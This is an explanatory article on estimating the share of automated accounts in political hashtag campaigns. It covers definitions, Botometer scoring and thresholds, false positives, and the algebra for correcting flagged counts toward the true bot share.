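# Estimating the share of automated accounts in political hashtag campaigns

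## What the bot share of a hashtag campaign measures

When a political hashtag spreads on social media, journalists often ask how many of the accounts using it are bots, or accounts run by software. Researchers answer with a bot share, which is the number of bots divided by the number of accounts in a stated dataset. The figure attracts attention because a hashtag looks popular when many accounts use it, and software can supply those accounts. Almost all of the research concerns Twitter, now called X. *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (Gorwa and Guilbeault, 2018) explains that Facebook gave outside researchers too little data to study bots there.

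The bot share of a hashtag campaign depends on what counts as a bot, which accounts make up the total, and the period covered. Tan, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *BotPercent*, estimated bot shares for whole communities on Twitter and found that the share in discussions of issues such as abortion and immigration rose and fell with major political events. The date on which the researcher looks up the accounts also matters, because some of them will have disappeared since they posted.

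### What counts as a bot

An account is a bot if software produces most of its posts or reposts. A bot need not be deceptive. For example, Ng and Carley (2025), in *What is a Social Media Bot?*, found @CoronaUpdateBot in their Twitter data, which posted public health information and had the word "bot" in its name.

A social bot is a bot whose operator presents it as a human user, usually to influence others. Gorwa and Guilbeault describe an early political case from Russia in 2011, when a bot campaign clogged the hashtags activists were using to discuss the presidential election on Twitter. *Do Social Bots Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2017) distinguishes social bots from other bots by how closely they imitate people. A program that only sends out masses of messages is a bot, but it doesn't resemble a person enough to be a social bot.

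Many papers do not distinguish between the two terms. *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (2023) uses them interchangeably for any account that is "totally or partially automated". Ng and Carley collected eighteen academic definitions dating from 2016 to 2024. All of them involve automation, but only some also require malice or the imitation of humans. Two studies can therefore report different bot shares for the same hashtag even if they agree on the facts about every account.

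Partly automated accounts, often called cyborgs in the literature, are run by both software and a person. During the 2017 British general election, some users volunteered their real profiles for automated political posting, according to Gorwa and Guilbeault. These users were real people who presumably held the opinions posted, but they did not write the posts. There is no agreed threshold for how much automation makes an account a cyborg. Gorwa and Guilbeault ask whether the term covers someone who schedules tweets with a tool such as TweetDeck, or a broadcaster whose account posts automatically with occasional human oversight. If a bot is an account run mainly by software, a volunteered profile is a bot for as long as software writes most of its posts, and the account of someone who schedules a few tweets is not. This definition is hard to apply in practice because an outside researcher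 rarely knows who or what wrote a given post.

An inauthentic account misrepresents who runs it or why, and it may involve no software. The standard example is the Internet Research Agency, a company outside St Petersburg with links to the Russian government, which reportedly employed hundreds of people to post pro-Russian content under invented identities. News coverage of the 2016 American election often called these accounts "Russian bots". The makers of Botometer, a widely used bot detection tool, address this confusion in Magdalene's *How Many Bots are on Twitter?* (2022), pointing out that being fake doesn't make an account a bot, or vice versa.

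Suppose a campaign pays one person to run ten accounts under invented names and type every post by hand. A count of inauthentic accounts would include all ten, but a count of bots would include none, because no software is posting. *The Art of Social Bots* (2019) explicitly excludes accounts run by real users, including human spammers and trolls, from its definition of social bots, even when their activity is malicious. If the other ninety accounts using the hashtag belonged to ordinary users, a headline could report either 0 percent bots or 10 percent inauthentic accounts. @CoronaUpdateBot, by contrast, would count as a bot but not as an inauthentic account. The ten hand-run accounts, which a bot share excludes by design, are probably more troubling to someone worried about faked popular support.

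### Accounts, posts and the whole platform

Bots can make up a small part of a campaign's accounts and a much larger part of its posts. First Draft's guide for journalists, *Reporting on a new age of digital astroturfing*, gives an example from the 2017 British election. It took two random samples of 5,000 accounts, one from those that had mentioned the Twitter handle of the Labour leader, Jeremy Corbyn, and one from those that had mentioned the handle of the Conservative prime minister, Theresa May. It then identified the high-frequency posters, using the Oxford Internet Institute's threshold of more than 50 tweets a day on average.

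Almost 7 percent of the accounts mentioning Corbyn met the rule, and they wrote more than 19 percent of the mentions. For May, the figures were more than 10 percent of the accounts and 22 percent of the mentions. The conversation around May looks about one and a half times as automated as the one around Corbyn when measured by accounts, but the two are nearly level when measured by posts. Both comparisons are correct, so a journalist could use the same data to report a striking contrast or almost none.

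The First Draft figures use the 50-a-day rule as a stand-in for automation, so they are not strictly bot shares. First Draft acknowledged that the rule also catches some prolific journalists. The figures also cover accounts that mention a person, whether or not they support that person. The posts that May's high-frequency mentioners retweeted most were overwhelmingly hostile to her, so "10 percent of the accounts mentioning May" does not mean 10 percent of her following. The bot share of a hashtag can be misread in the same way, because opponents use the hashtag too.

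Pew Research Center (2018) found a similar concentration outside elections. The 500 most active suspected bots posted 22 percent of the tweeted links to popular news and current events sites, while the 500 most active human users posted about 6 percent. The share of posts is the better guide to what readers are likely to see, but "bot share" means the share of accounts. It measures how much of the apparent crowd is automated, which is usually what people want to know about a protest.

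A campaign's bot share also differs from the share for a whole platform. The platform figure became famous in 2022, when Elon Musk agreed to buy Twitter and then tried to withdraw. Musk demanded proof that bots made up fewer than 5 percent of users, as Schuetz (2022) reported in *Elon Musk says Twitter is breaching deal by refusing to disclose info*. In its court filing of August 2022, reprinted in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Twitter v. Musk* (2022), Twitter made the narrower claim that "false or spam accounts" were "fewer than 5% of our mDAU". Monetizable daily active users (mDAU) are roughly the accounts that log in on a given day through a product that can show advertising or that users pay for. Human reviewers with access to private data checked about 100 of these accounts a day, or some 9,000 a quarter.

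Musk's side ran accounts from Twitter's public stream of posts through Botometer and replied that a third of visible accounts might have been false or spam in early July. Twitter objected that the stream included many accounts that were not among its daily users and missed most of its daily users, because most people who log in on a given day do not post. The two estimates could not directly contradict each other, since they had different numerators and denominators.

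An earlier paper, *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (Varol, Ferrara and colleagues, 2017), used a different denominator. It estimated that 9 to 15 percent of active English-language accounts were bots, counting only accounts with at least 200 tweets in total and at least 90 in a three-month window as active. This excludes people who only read Twitter.

None of these numbers can be applied to a particular hashtag. When Ng and Carley ran one detection program on seven collections of tweets about public events, covering about 200 million users, bots averaged about 20 percent of the accounts but reached 43 percent in the collection on the 2020 American elections. Tan and colleagues estimated that bots made 8 to 14 percent of the interactions with Musk's poll on reinstating Donald Trump's account, and found higher levels around cryptocurrency than around most other subjects. A campaign in which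 20 percent of accounts are bots may be ordinary for a political topic, even if the share across the whole platform is 5 percent.

### From participants to flagged accounts

Even with the definition, the hashtag and the dates fixed, nobody counts the bots in a campaign directly. The published figure comes at the end of a chain:

took part → collected → still available → scored → flagged

The participants in a hashtag campaign are all the accounts that used the hashtag in the chosen period. The researcher collects some of them, depending on what the platform supplies and which search terms the query contains. Some of the collected accounts disappear before the researcher checks whether they are automated, because their owners delete them or the platform suspends them. *Social Cybersecurity Chapter 13* (2020), a case study of Twitter posts about COVID-19, looked up its collected accounts again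 and estimated that about 7 percent had been deleted or suspended. A study loses fewer accounts this way if it scores them as the posts come in.

The detection tool then gives each remaining account a bot score, usually a number from 0 to 1 that ranks accounts by how bot-like they look. *Social Bots' Sentiment Engagement in Health Emergencies* notes that Botometer sometimes returns no score, for example when the platform has suspended the account. Finally, the researcher picks a threshold and flags every account with a higher score as a bot, though some of these flags may be wrong.

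Accounts drop out of the count through collection, deletion, suspension and missing scores. These losses change the bot share only if bots and humans drop out at different rates. If a platform removed a tenth of each, the share would stay the same. Flagging, by contrast, can mislabel accounts that remain in the count.

The choice of denominator along this chain can change the result considerably. Li, Vasarhelyi and Vedres (2026), in *Social bots weaken activist cohesion*, collected tweets from more than a million users during the Black Lives Matter protests of June 2020 and narrowed these users to a core of 92,078 well-connected accounts. They flagged 50,982 of these accounts as bots, classed 27,221 as human and left the rest unlabelled. They report a bot share of 55 percent, which is the share of the whole core. Dividing by the labelled accounts alone would give 65 percent. Neither figure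 is the share for the original collection, because more than nine-tenths of its users lie outside the core.

### The lower-bound claim

Researchers often present their final estimate of the bot share as cautious. Varol and colleagues called even their upper figure of 15 percent "a conservative estimate", because the people who labelled their example accounts could have mistaken sophisticated bots for humans. Musk's lawyers spoke of a "conservative floor". Tools miss some bots, and platforms remove others before anyone counts them. The question is whether these omissions make the flagged share of a hashtag campaign a lower bound, which the true bot share cannot fall below.

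The argument that the count is a lower bound considers only errors that make it too small. Missed bots do not make the count a lower bound if it also includes humans, and some critics think this second error dominates. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022) concluded that studies of this kind had "just investigated false positives and artifacts", meaning that the flagged accounts were largely people. That is a sweeping verdict on a whole field.

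Three measures describe how often a method is wrong. Sensitivity is the fraction of bots that it flags. Specificity is the fraction of humans that it does not flag, so the false positive rate is one minus the specificity. Precision is the fraction of flagged accounts that are bots. Varol and colleagues, treating human annotators' judgements as the truth, reported a false positive rate of 0.15 and a false negative rate (the fraction of bots missed) of 0.11. For an imaginary campaign of 100 accounts, 20 of them bots, those rates give the following result, rounded to whole accounts.

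| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bots | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Humans | 12 | 68 | 80 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The method correctly flags 18 of the 20 bots, a sensitivity of 90 percent, and correctly clears 68 of the 80 humans, a specificity of 85 percent. Its precision is only 60 percent, because humans outnumber bots four to one and even a modest error rate among them adds 12 false flags to the 18 correct ones. The two missed bots are consistent with the lower-bound argument, but the false flags more than offset them. A researcher who counted the flags would report a bot share of 30 percent, when the true share is 20 percent.

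## How accounts are scored as automated or human

The errors in that example come from the scoring method. Outsiders cannot see whether a person or a program sent a post, so every method relies on visible signs that tend to go with automation. Researchers count an account's posts, read its profile, compare it with other accounts in the campaign, or train a program on examples of known bots. A bot missed by one method may be easy to detect with another, which is one reason two studies of the same hashtag can flag different accounts.

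### Activity rules

Counting posts is the simplest method. Kollanyi, Howard and Woolley (2016), in *Bots and Automation over Twitter during the U.S. Election*, collected 18.9 million tweets that carried election hashtags between 1 and 9 November 2016. They called an account highly automated if it averaged at least 50 tweets a day on those hashtags, or 450 over the nine days. First Draft later used the same threshold for the British election.

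Only 4,160 of the 3.7 million accounts reached the threshold. These accounts, about 0.1 percent of the total, wrote almost 18 percent of the tweets. They tweeted roughly 90 times a day each, compared with once every two days for the average account in the collection.

The rule's main advantage is that anyone who has the tweets can repeat the count. Its weakness is that posting speed is only loosely related to automation. Kollanyi and colleagues accepted that very active people can reach 50 tweets a day, especially if they mostly retweet, and that some bots post rarely until their operators activate them. If an operator runs 1,000 bots that each use a hashtag ten times a day, they add 10,000 posts daily, but the rule classifies none of them as bots. The rule also excludes an account's posts under other hashtags, so a bot that covers many subjects can stay below the threshold on each one. The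 0.1 percent is therefore a poor estimate of the bot share.

### Hand coding

A person who reads an account's posts can notice things that a count leaves out, such as whether the replies make sense. For their 2017 paper, Varol and colleagues hand-coded 3,000 Twitter accounts, drawing 300 at random from each tenth of the bot-score range to include both obvious and ambiguous cases. They and four volunteers looked at each account's profile, posts, retweets and exchanges with other users. The annotators had examples of bots and humans but no fixed rules, and they spent a little over half a minute on a typical account. They labeled each account "human", "bot" or "undecided", and the researchers dropped the undecided ones.

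Annotators who coded the same accounts agreed 75 percent of the time on average. This sounds better than it is, because two people who guess will also agree fairly often. A standard statistic, Cohen's kappa, corrects for that:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The annotators reached 75 percent agreement, with a kappa of 0.41. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 58 percent agreement, so the annotators achieved roughly two-fifths of the possible improvement over chance. They agreed less about accounts with high bot scores than about accounts with low ones.

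Hand coders miss bots that pass for people on a quick look, and they can also label people as bots. In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, Gallwitz and Kreil argue that coders who expect many bots mistake ordinary habits for automation, such as frequent retweeting or a username with digits in it. When Gallwitz and Kreil checked flagged accounts themselves, they also examined posting times and the apps that had sent the tweets, and in one sample they searched the wider internet for the people behind the accounts. This kind of check is more convincing but takes too long for a campaign of 100,000 accounts, so researchers hand-code a sample or use the labels to train a classifier.

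### Coordinated groups

Some bots look ordinary to a coder who examines them one at a time, because their operators give them plausible profiles and posts written by people. The automation shows only when many of them act together. *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots* (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2019) reviews several methods that compare accounts with one another. DeBot finds accounts that tweet in synchrony. Another method encodes each account's history as a string of symbols, such as one for a tweet and another for a retweet, and looks for accounts that share a long identical stretch. Other methods look for accounts that post similar text. All of these methods group similar accounts, and none requires known bots as training examples.

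Comparing every pair of accounts takes a lot of computation, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of accounts. A campaign with 100,000 accounts has about five billion pairs. Two busy accounts will also share some hashtags by chance. To allow for this, Bruno, Lambiotte and Saracco (2021), in *Brexit and Bots*, a study of tweets around the 2019 British election, counted the hashtags that two accounts had both retweeted. They linked the accounts only if the overlap was larger than chance would produce, given how many hashtags each account used and how many accounts used each hashtag.

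They applied this test to accounts that Botometer had already flagged as bots. About 3 percent of the flagged accounts passed it in the largest community, which opposed Brexit, and about 12 percent passed it in a community of Donald Trump's supporters. Most of the flagged accounts showed no detectable coordination in their hashtags. They may have worked alone, coordinated in some other way, or not been bots.

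Group detection misses bots that work alone, and it can miss groups whose members vary their timing and wording. It also picks up people who coordinate openly. Activists often agree to post the same slogan at the same hour, and in the data they can look much like a network of bots. A cluster of similar accounts on a protest hashtag is good evidence of organisation, but a researcher needs more evidence to call it automated.

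### Botometer and its scores

According to Yang and colleagues, supervised classifiers are the most common approach. Researchers gather accounts already labelled as bot or human, and a program finds patterns in their measurable features that separate the two groups. The program then uses those patterns to score new accounts. The best-known example is Botometer, which researchers at Indiana University launched in May 2014 as BotOrNot. *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (Elmas, 2026) analysed Botometer's logs from September 2020 to June 2023 and found 251 million queries about 99 million accounts. Bulk users, such as researchers checking long lists of accounts, sent 97.5 percent of the queries.

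The version that Varol and colleagues describe collected up to 200 of an account's recent tweets and up to 100 recent tweets that mentioned it. From these it computed 1,150 features, and the 2018 version raised the number to 1,209. The features fall into six groups:

- the profile, for example the account's age and the number of digits in its username
- the accounts it interacts with, such as how old and how popular they are
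- the network that its retweets and mentions form
- timing, such as the gaps between tweets
- the wording of its tweets
- the emotional tone of its tweets

The total is so high because the program describes a single quantity in many ways. For example, it records the shortest, longest, median and average gap between tweets, and four measures of how the gaps vary.

A random forest then turns the features into a score. It consists of many decision trees, 100 in the 2017 version, each of which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the account's features and labels the account a bot or a human. The raw score is the fraction of trees that label the account a bot, so if 30 of 100 trees do, the score is 0.3. Many users wrongly took this to mean that the account had a 30 percent chance of being a bot, or that software wrote 30 percent of its posts.

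In the third version, of May 2018, the makers tried to bring the scores closer to what users expected. Raw scores bunched together in the middle of the range, so the makers calibrated them by fitting an S-shaped curve that converts each raw score into an estimated probability. This doesn't change the ranking of accounts. However, the calibrated score is a probability only for a population like the training data, which Yang and colleagues describe as roughly half bots. The website showed the score on a scale from 0 to 5 to discourage people from reading it as the chance that a given account was a bot.

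Botometer gave that chance separately, as the "complete automation probability". It uses Bayes' rule, which combines the evidence from the score with an assumption about how common bots are in the first place. Botometer assumes 15 percent:

P(bot | score) = 0.15 × P(score | bot) ÷ [0.15 × P(score | bot) + 0.85 × P(score | human)]

Here P(score | bot) is how common the score is among bots, and P(score | human) is how common it is among humans. The makers estimated both from labelled accounts.

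If a score is four times as common among bots as among humans, an account with that score has an 80 percent chance of being a bot in a population that is half bots. Botometer assumes that 15 percent of accounts are bots, which lowers the chance to 41 percent. The chance would be 73 percent if bots made up 40 percent of a hashtag's accounts, and 17 percent if they made up 5 percent. A researcher who uses Botometer's automation probability on a hashtag has therefore already assumed that 15 percent of its accounts are bots.

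A classifier is weakest on bots unlike those in its training data. Varol and colleagues found that older, simple bots mostly scored around 0.9 and humans around 0.1, while the newer bots in their hand-coded sample clustered around 0.6. A high threshold would miss many of these newer bots. Adding new examples to the training data helps, and the third version of Botometer used seven collections of accounts where the first had used one. But its makers can add a kind of bot only after someone has found it. Supervised classifiers also do badly on coordinated bots that post text written by people. Some of Botometer's features are designed for English, so it offers a second score without them, which should be used for a protest in another language.

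Botometer can no longer score a new campaign. Twitter tightened access to its data in 2023, and Elmas gives 30 June of that year as Botometer's last day of sustained operation. The team revived the tool in September 2024 as Botometer X, which provides past scores, so recent papers that rely on Botometer tend to concern old tweets. For example, *Echoes of Automation* (Bal and Pacheco, 2025) uses stored scores from a related tool, BotometerLite, to study Brazilian politics from 2018 to 2022.

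### How the threshold makes the share

Botometer has no official threshold for turning its scores into a bot share. Elmas writes that researchers conventionally read scores near 0 as confidently human-like and scores near 1 as confidently bot-like. He reports results at 0.2 and 0.8, which leaves a wide range of scores in between.

The share of accounts counted as bots can depend heavily on the score threshold. Gallwitz and Kreil repeated a study by Keller and Klinger (2019), who had used Botometer on the Twitter followers of seven German political parties around the 2017 election. In May 2019 they scored 521,991 followers of the same parties. Just over half of the accounts counted as bots at Keller and Klinger's threshold of 0.76, and two-thirds did at the more common 0.5. Gallwitz and Kreil also re-examined a study of vaccine tweets by Dunn and colleagues (2020), which had used a threshold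 of 0.5.

| Study | Accounts | Threshold | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keller and Klinger | Followers of German parties, 2017 | 0.76 on the score | 7.1%, rising to 9.9% |
| Gallwitz and Kreil | Followers of German parties, 2019 | 0.76 on the score | 51.8% |
| Gallwitz and Kreil | The same followers | 0.5 on the score | 67% |
| Dunn and colleagues | Accounts tweeting about vaccines, 2017–2019 | 0.5 on the score | about 4% |
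| Bruno and colleagues | Accounts tweeting about Brexit, 2019 | 0.43 on the automation probability | about 7%, by design |

The two German studies are not comparable, even though both used a threshold of 0.76. The share of followers scored as automated rose fivefold in 20 months, but Gallwitz and Kreil saw no sign of a real change among the followers. The May 2018 calibration probably contributed to the rise. It spread out scores that had bunched in the middle, so far more accounts could exceed the threshold.

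The Brexit threshold, an automation probability of 0.43, is on a different scale from the others, so it may be less lenient than it looks. If both scales were perfectly calibrated, it would correspond to a score of about 0.81. Bruno and colleagues credit the number to Varol and colleagues, whose paper predates the automation probability and set its thresholds on the score. They also justify the threshold on the grounds that it classified the top 7 percent of users as bots.

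Researchers who use a threshold of this kind set the overall share in advance, but they can still measure how the share changes over time. Accounts flagged as bots made up about 2 percent of daily users in the first part of the period and 11 percent on election day. Bruno and colleagues found a similar relative increase when they flagged anything from the top 1 percent to the top 10 percent, and concluded that someone had injected bots into the discussion. A rush of occasional users on election day might also have produced the increase. The newly flagged accounts usually made a single retweet about Brexit, and Gallwitz and Kreil found that Botometer often gives high scores to accounts with little activity.

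The threshold also affects how the bots in a study appear to behave. In their study of Brazilian bots, Bal and Pacheco used thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. At 0.5, the accounts they classed as bots were steadier in emotional tone than the humans. At 0.9, the bots' tone swung more sharply than the humans', and replies grew from about a quarter of the bots' tweets to nearly 80 percent after the 2018 election.

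### The estimate of 9 to 15 percent

Varol and colleagues chose each threshold by trying different values on accounts with known labels and keeping the one that classified the most accounts correctly. They then applied the classifier to about 14 million active English-language accounts from late 2015.

The estimated bot share depended on the training data. An older collection came from honeypots, accounts that researchers had set up to post meaningless messages, assuming that only bots would follow them. A classifier trained only on this collection put the bot share at 9 percent. One trained only on newer, hand-coded accounts put it as high as 15 percent, and mixtures of the two datasets gave results in between. Varol and colleagues considered 9 percent the more conservative figure because the honeypot data lacked the more sophisticated recent bots.

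They cautioned that both figures might miss some bots, including any that had fooled the annotators, but the way they chose the threshold probably pushed the estimate up. About half of the accounts in the honeypot collection were bots, as were about a third of the hand-coded accounts that the team later released. A threshold that works best on such a mixture is too lenient for a population with 9 to 15 percent bots, because a larger share of its accounts are humans who could be flagged by mistake. Two years later, Yang and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, warned that a count that doesn't adjust for the background share of bots will be too high.

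The estimate is now mainly of historical interest, but it came from an early version of Botometer, and later versions use it as the assumed 15 percent in the automation probability.

### Is the method circular?

Gallwitz and Kreil argue that any count of this kind is circular. Let p be the true bot share, and let x stand for the features of an account. A classifier that makes as few mistakes as possible should flag the account when

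p × P(x | bot) > (1 − p) × P(x | human)

An account is more likely to be a bot than a human only if its features are more than (1 − p) ÷ p times as common among bots as among humans, where p is the share of accounts that are bots. If half of all accounts are bots, any ratio above 1 is enough. If 15 percent are, the ratio must exceed 5.7. Lowering the threshold therefore amounts to assuming that bots are more common, and it also labels more accounts as bots. Researchers can choose a threshold that moves the estimate toward the bot share they expect, even though the study is supposed to measure that share.

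Gallwitz and Kreil acknowledge that every reasonable threshold would give nearly the same share of bots if bots and humans had almost completely separate scores. Botometer's scores are far less separated. About 15 percent of the German followers scored between 0.5 and 0.76, two published thresholds, so choosing one over the other changed the estimated share by 15 percentage points.

The argument is a sound objection to raw counts, but classifiers can still help estimate a bot share. If a researcher knows what fraction of bots and what fraction of humans a given threshold flags, they can correct the count for both kinds of error without guessing how common bots are. These two fractions are hard to learn without relying on the score itself. The most direct way is to hand-check a random sample of accounts from the same campaign. The sample has to include unflagged accounts, because flagged ones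 can reveal false positives but not missed bots. Gallwitz and Kreil checked only flagged accounts, so their work doesn't measure how many bots were missed.

Publishing the list of flagged accounts would let others repeat the check. Gallwitz and Kreil, who obtained such data from only one team, Dunn and colleagues, recommend that readers ignore any claimed bot share that comes without a list. Choosing the threshold before looking at the scores would prevent researchers from picking one that gives the result they want, though the threshold could still be a bad one.

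### Requiring two models to agree

Another safeguard is to flag an account only if two detectors classify it as a bot. Li, Vásárhelyi and Vedres (2024) did this in *Social bots sour activist sentiment without eroding engagement*, which studied tweets about the climate group Extinction Rebellion from November and December 2019. They counted an account as a bot if its Botometer automation probability was at least 0.65 and at least one of three models they had trained also classified it as a bot. They flagged 44,121 of 93,499 accounts, which is 47 percent, though they report 48.

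Counting an account as a bot only when two detectors both flag it reduces false positives but misses more bots. In a hypothetical campaign of 1,000 accounts, 200 of them bots, a detector that catches 80 percent of bots and wrongly flags 10 percent of humans would flag 160 bots and 80 humans, for an estimated bot share of 24 percent. If two such detectors made errors independently, only 128 bots and 8 humans would be flagged by both, and the estimate would fall to just under 14 percent. The true share is 20 percent, so requiring both detectors to agree would replace an overestimate with an underestimate.

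Li and colleagues also required both sides to agree before labeling an account human, so accounts on which the detectors disagree get no label. The imaginary campaign would have 208 such accounts, and excluding them from the total would raise the automated share from 14 to 17 percent. The team collected 122,130 users but based its published share on 93,499, and disagreements presumably explain some of the gap. The flagged accounts make up 36 percent of all the users collected.

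Even so, 47 percent is surprisingly high for a rule that should err on the low side. The discussion may really have been full of bots, or the detectors may have made the same mistakes. The team trained its models on public collections of labelled accounts, as Botometer's makers did, and programs that learn from similar examples tend to make similar mistakes. Gallwitz and Kreil report that some accounts in Botometer's public data were labelled "bot" because they seemed to have joined "follow trains", in which users follow one another to gain followers quickly. Human activists do this too, so such labels are a particular concern when studying protests. Li and colleagues found that the main patterns held at thresholds from 0.60 to 0.75, but a stricter threshold cannot correct mistakes in the labels used to produce the score.

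### Accounts run by language models

All the campaigns described so far took place before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. An operator can now have a language model write varied posts and reply to other users in a consistent voice, at very little cost. This weakens any method that looks for repetition or clumsy wording, and it makes hand coding harder. Li and colleagues say even experts would find it almost impossible to tell such accounts from human ones, though their data are too old to test this.

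Veit and Lones (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Transformer Models in Social Bot Detection*, compared six models on samples from TwiBot-22, a collection of one million Twitter users. Three were text classifiers that they trained on labelled accounts. Using profile data alone, these classified 76 to 77 percent of accounts correctly, and the figures for the best one imply that it wrongly flagged about a quarter of the humans. The other three were small general-purpose language models, which were given the same data and asked whether each account was a bot. They were right 30 to 57 percent of the time, when guessing would give about 50. The lowest figure came from a model that gave no usable answer for 45 percent of the accounts. These three language models were far weaker than the leading ones of 2026, so their results are a poor guide to how well language models can detect bots.

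Adding each account's three latest tweets made the language models less accurate and did not improve the accuracy of the trained classifiers. A few tweets apparently contain little that distinguishes a bot from a human, even in a collection from 2022. The labels in TwiBot-22 also come partly from older classifiers, so a new detector can score well by reproducing their results. The test does not separate out accounts run by language models, and the detectors might do better or worse on those.

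*FISSION* (Yang, Nieweglowski and Yaish, 2026) reports 99.2 percent accuracy on Twitter accounts with a method that needs few labels. The method splits each account's history into pieces, learns which pieces belong together, and then learns which accounts are bots. But the Twitter accounts come from a dataset published in 2015, in which the median human has 864 recorded posts and the median bot has 23, so the two are easy to tell apart. The paper also warns that labels are scarce and ageing, and that high accuracy on one dataset may not carry over to another platform or period. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the method would classify accounts run by current language models.

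Signs that do not depend on the text are the most likely to remain useful as automated writing improves. Elmas points to recent work that proposes using features of an account's history, which are harder to fake than its posts. Methods that compare the timing of many accounts may also keep some of their value, since better writing does not hide 500 accounts becoming active in the same minute.

Platforms can remove accounts and test who is behind them, which outside researchers cannot do. X removed 42,000 AI chatbot accounts in July as part of a campaign against automated replies, according to *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (The News International, 2026). *X adds liveness check to counter bots* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in October the company introduced a test of whether a person is behind a suspicious profile. The number of removals is not a detection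 rate, because nobody outside the company knows how many such accounts it missed. A liveness check is stronger evidence than a bot score, but it shows only that a person was present at the time of the test, and that person can still use software to post.

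## How scoring errors raise or lower the share

Missed bots lower the reported share, and false positives raise it. Which effect is larger depends on the method's two error rates and on the true bot share.

### The flagged share

Let p be the true bot share of a dataset. The method catches a fraction Se of the bots (its sensitivity), so correctly flagged bots make up Se × p of all accounts. Humans make up the remaining 1 − p. The method clears a fraction Sp of them (its specificity) and wrongly flags the rest, which adds (1 − Sp) × (1 − p). The flagged share, q, is the sum:

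q = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

For the imaginary campaign of 100 accounts in the first section, the formula gives 0.90 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.30, which matches the 30 flagged accounts in that section's table.

Gathering the terms in p shows how the flagged share responds to the true one:

q = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1) × p

The flagged share changes linearly with the true bot share. It equals the false positive rate when the dataset has no bots and the sensitivity when every account is a bot. A method that wrongly flags 15 percent of humans will therefore give a bot share of 15 percent for a campaign with no bots.

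The slope of the line, Se + Sp − 1, is less than 1 for any imperfect method, so the flagged share moves less than the true share. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery that uses the same algebra, shows that subtracting one flagged share from another cancels the constant term, leaving the true difference multiplied by the slope. In the imaginary campaign the slope is 0.75, so a rise of 20 points in the true share would appear as a rise of 15 points. Comparisons between two dates are safer than single figures in this respect, but only if the error rates are the same on both dates.

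### Working back to the true share

Solving the same equation for p gives a correction:

p = (q + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

In the imaginary campaign, this is (0.30 + 0.85 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.15 ÷ 0.75 = 0.20, the true share. The formula is called the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on disease screening. Researchers who work with classifiers call it the adjusted count. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) applies it to antibody tests, which have the same problem: some infected people test negative and some uninfected people test positive. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) uses it to correct the results of an automated judge that checked text for authoritarian views.

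The correction gives a negative share when the flagged share is smaller than the false positive rate. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) calls such a result meaningless as a prevalence, and *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets the estimate to zero. Setting it to zero is reasonable when the shortfall is small enough to be due to chance, but a large shortfall means that the error rates don't apply to the dataset.

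Varol and colleagues estimated that 9 to 15 percent of accounts were automated, and their method had a false positive rate of 15 percent in a hand-coded sample. At that rate, it would flag at least 15 percent of any large collection, so the rate must have been lower in the full collection. The sample covered the whole score range equally, so it probably contained a larger share of humans with high scores than the full collection did.

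The correction also fails when Se + Sp = 1. The method then flags bots and humans at the same rate, so the flagged share does not depend on the true share, and the formula divides by zero. When Se + Sp is close to 1, the formula gives an answer but greatly magnifies any error in the inputs.

A method with low sensitivity can also flag nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated check on AI agents that found only about a fifth of the known types of fault. In one batch, the check reported no faults even though some were present. Reweighting zero flags could not recover the true number. The activity rule would likewise flag nothing on a small hashtag where no account reaches 50 tweets a day, even if some accounts were automated.

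### The break-even share

A raw count is exactly right when the missed bots and the false positives are equal in number. Setting q equal to p and rearranging gives

(1 − Se) × p = (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

with missed bots on the left and wrongly flagged humans on the right. The value of p that balances them is the break-even share:

break-even share = (1 − Sp) ÷ [(1 − Sp) + (1 − Se)]

When the true share of bots is above the break-even share, missed bots outnumber false positives and the raw count is too low. When it is below, the raw count is too high. For the imaginary campaign, the break-even share is 0.15 ÷ (0.15 + 0.10), or 60 percent. So although the method classifies 85 to 90 percent of each group correctly, it overestimates the bot share in any campaign where bots make up less than 60 percent of the accounts.

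A detector's errors cancel out at a break-even share of bots, which depends only on the ratio of its two error rates. Above that share, its count is too low. A more accurate detector therefore does not necessarily give a safer lower bound. One that misses 1 percent of bots and flags 1 percent of humans breaks even when bots are 50 percent of accounts. One that misses 80 percent of bots and flags 1 percent of humans is much worse, but it breaks even at 1.2 percent, so its count is too low in almost any campaign with a noticeable number of bots. Raising the threshold for flagging an account lowers the break-even share, because the detector flags fewer humans and misses more bots.

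### Botometer's errors on known accounts

In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) measured Botometer's errors on 4,134 accounts. The humans were 516 German and 502 American politicians, represented by their official accounts. The bots were 928 mostly English-language accounts, many of them self-described bots, and 27 German-language ones. The rest came from the accounts that Varol and colleagues had coded by hand. Except for this last group, they chose accounts that a person could easily identify as human or bot.

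One study of the third version of Botometer collected scores every day for three months, from March to June 2019. It then drew a sample of 100,000 accounts with replacement, setting the share of bots at 15 percent to match the assumed share on Twitter. At a threshold of 0.76, which Keller and Klinger had used for German party followers, precision was 0.59 and sensitivity was 0.2.

With these figures, the tool flags 30 of the 150 bots in a campaign of 1,000 accounts. Those 30 are 59 percent of all flagged accounts, so it flags about 51 accounts, 21 of them human. The reported bot share is therefore 5.1 percent, about a third of the true 15 percent. A tool with low precision can still underestimate the share of bots.

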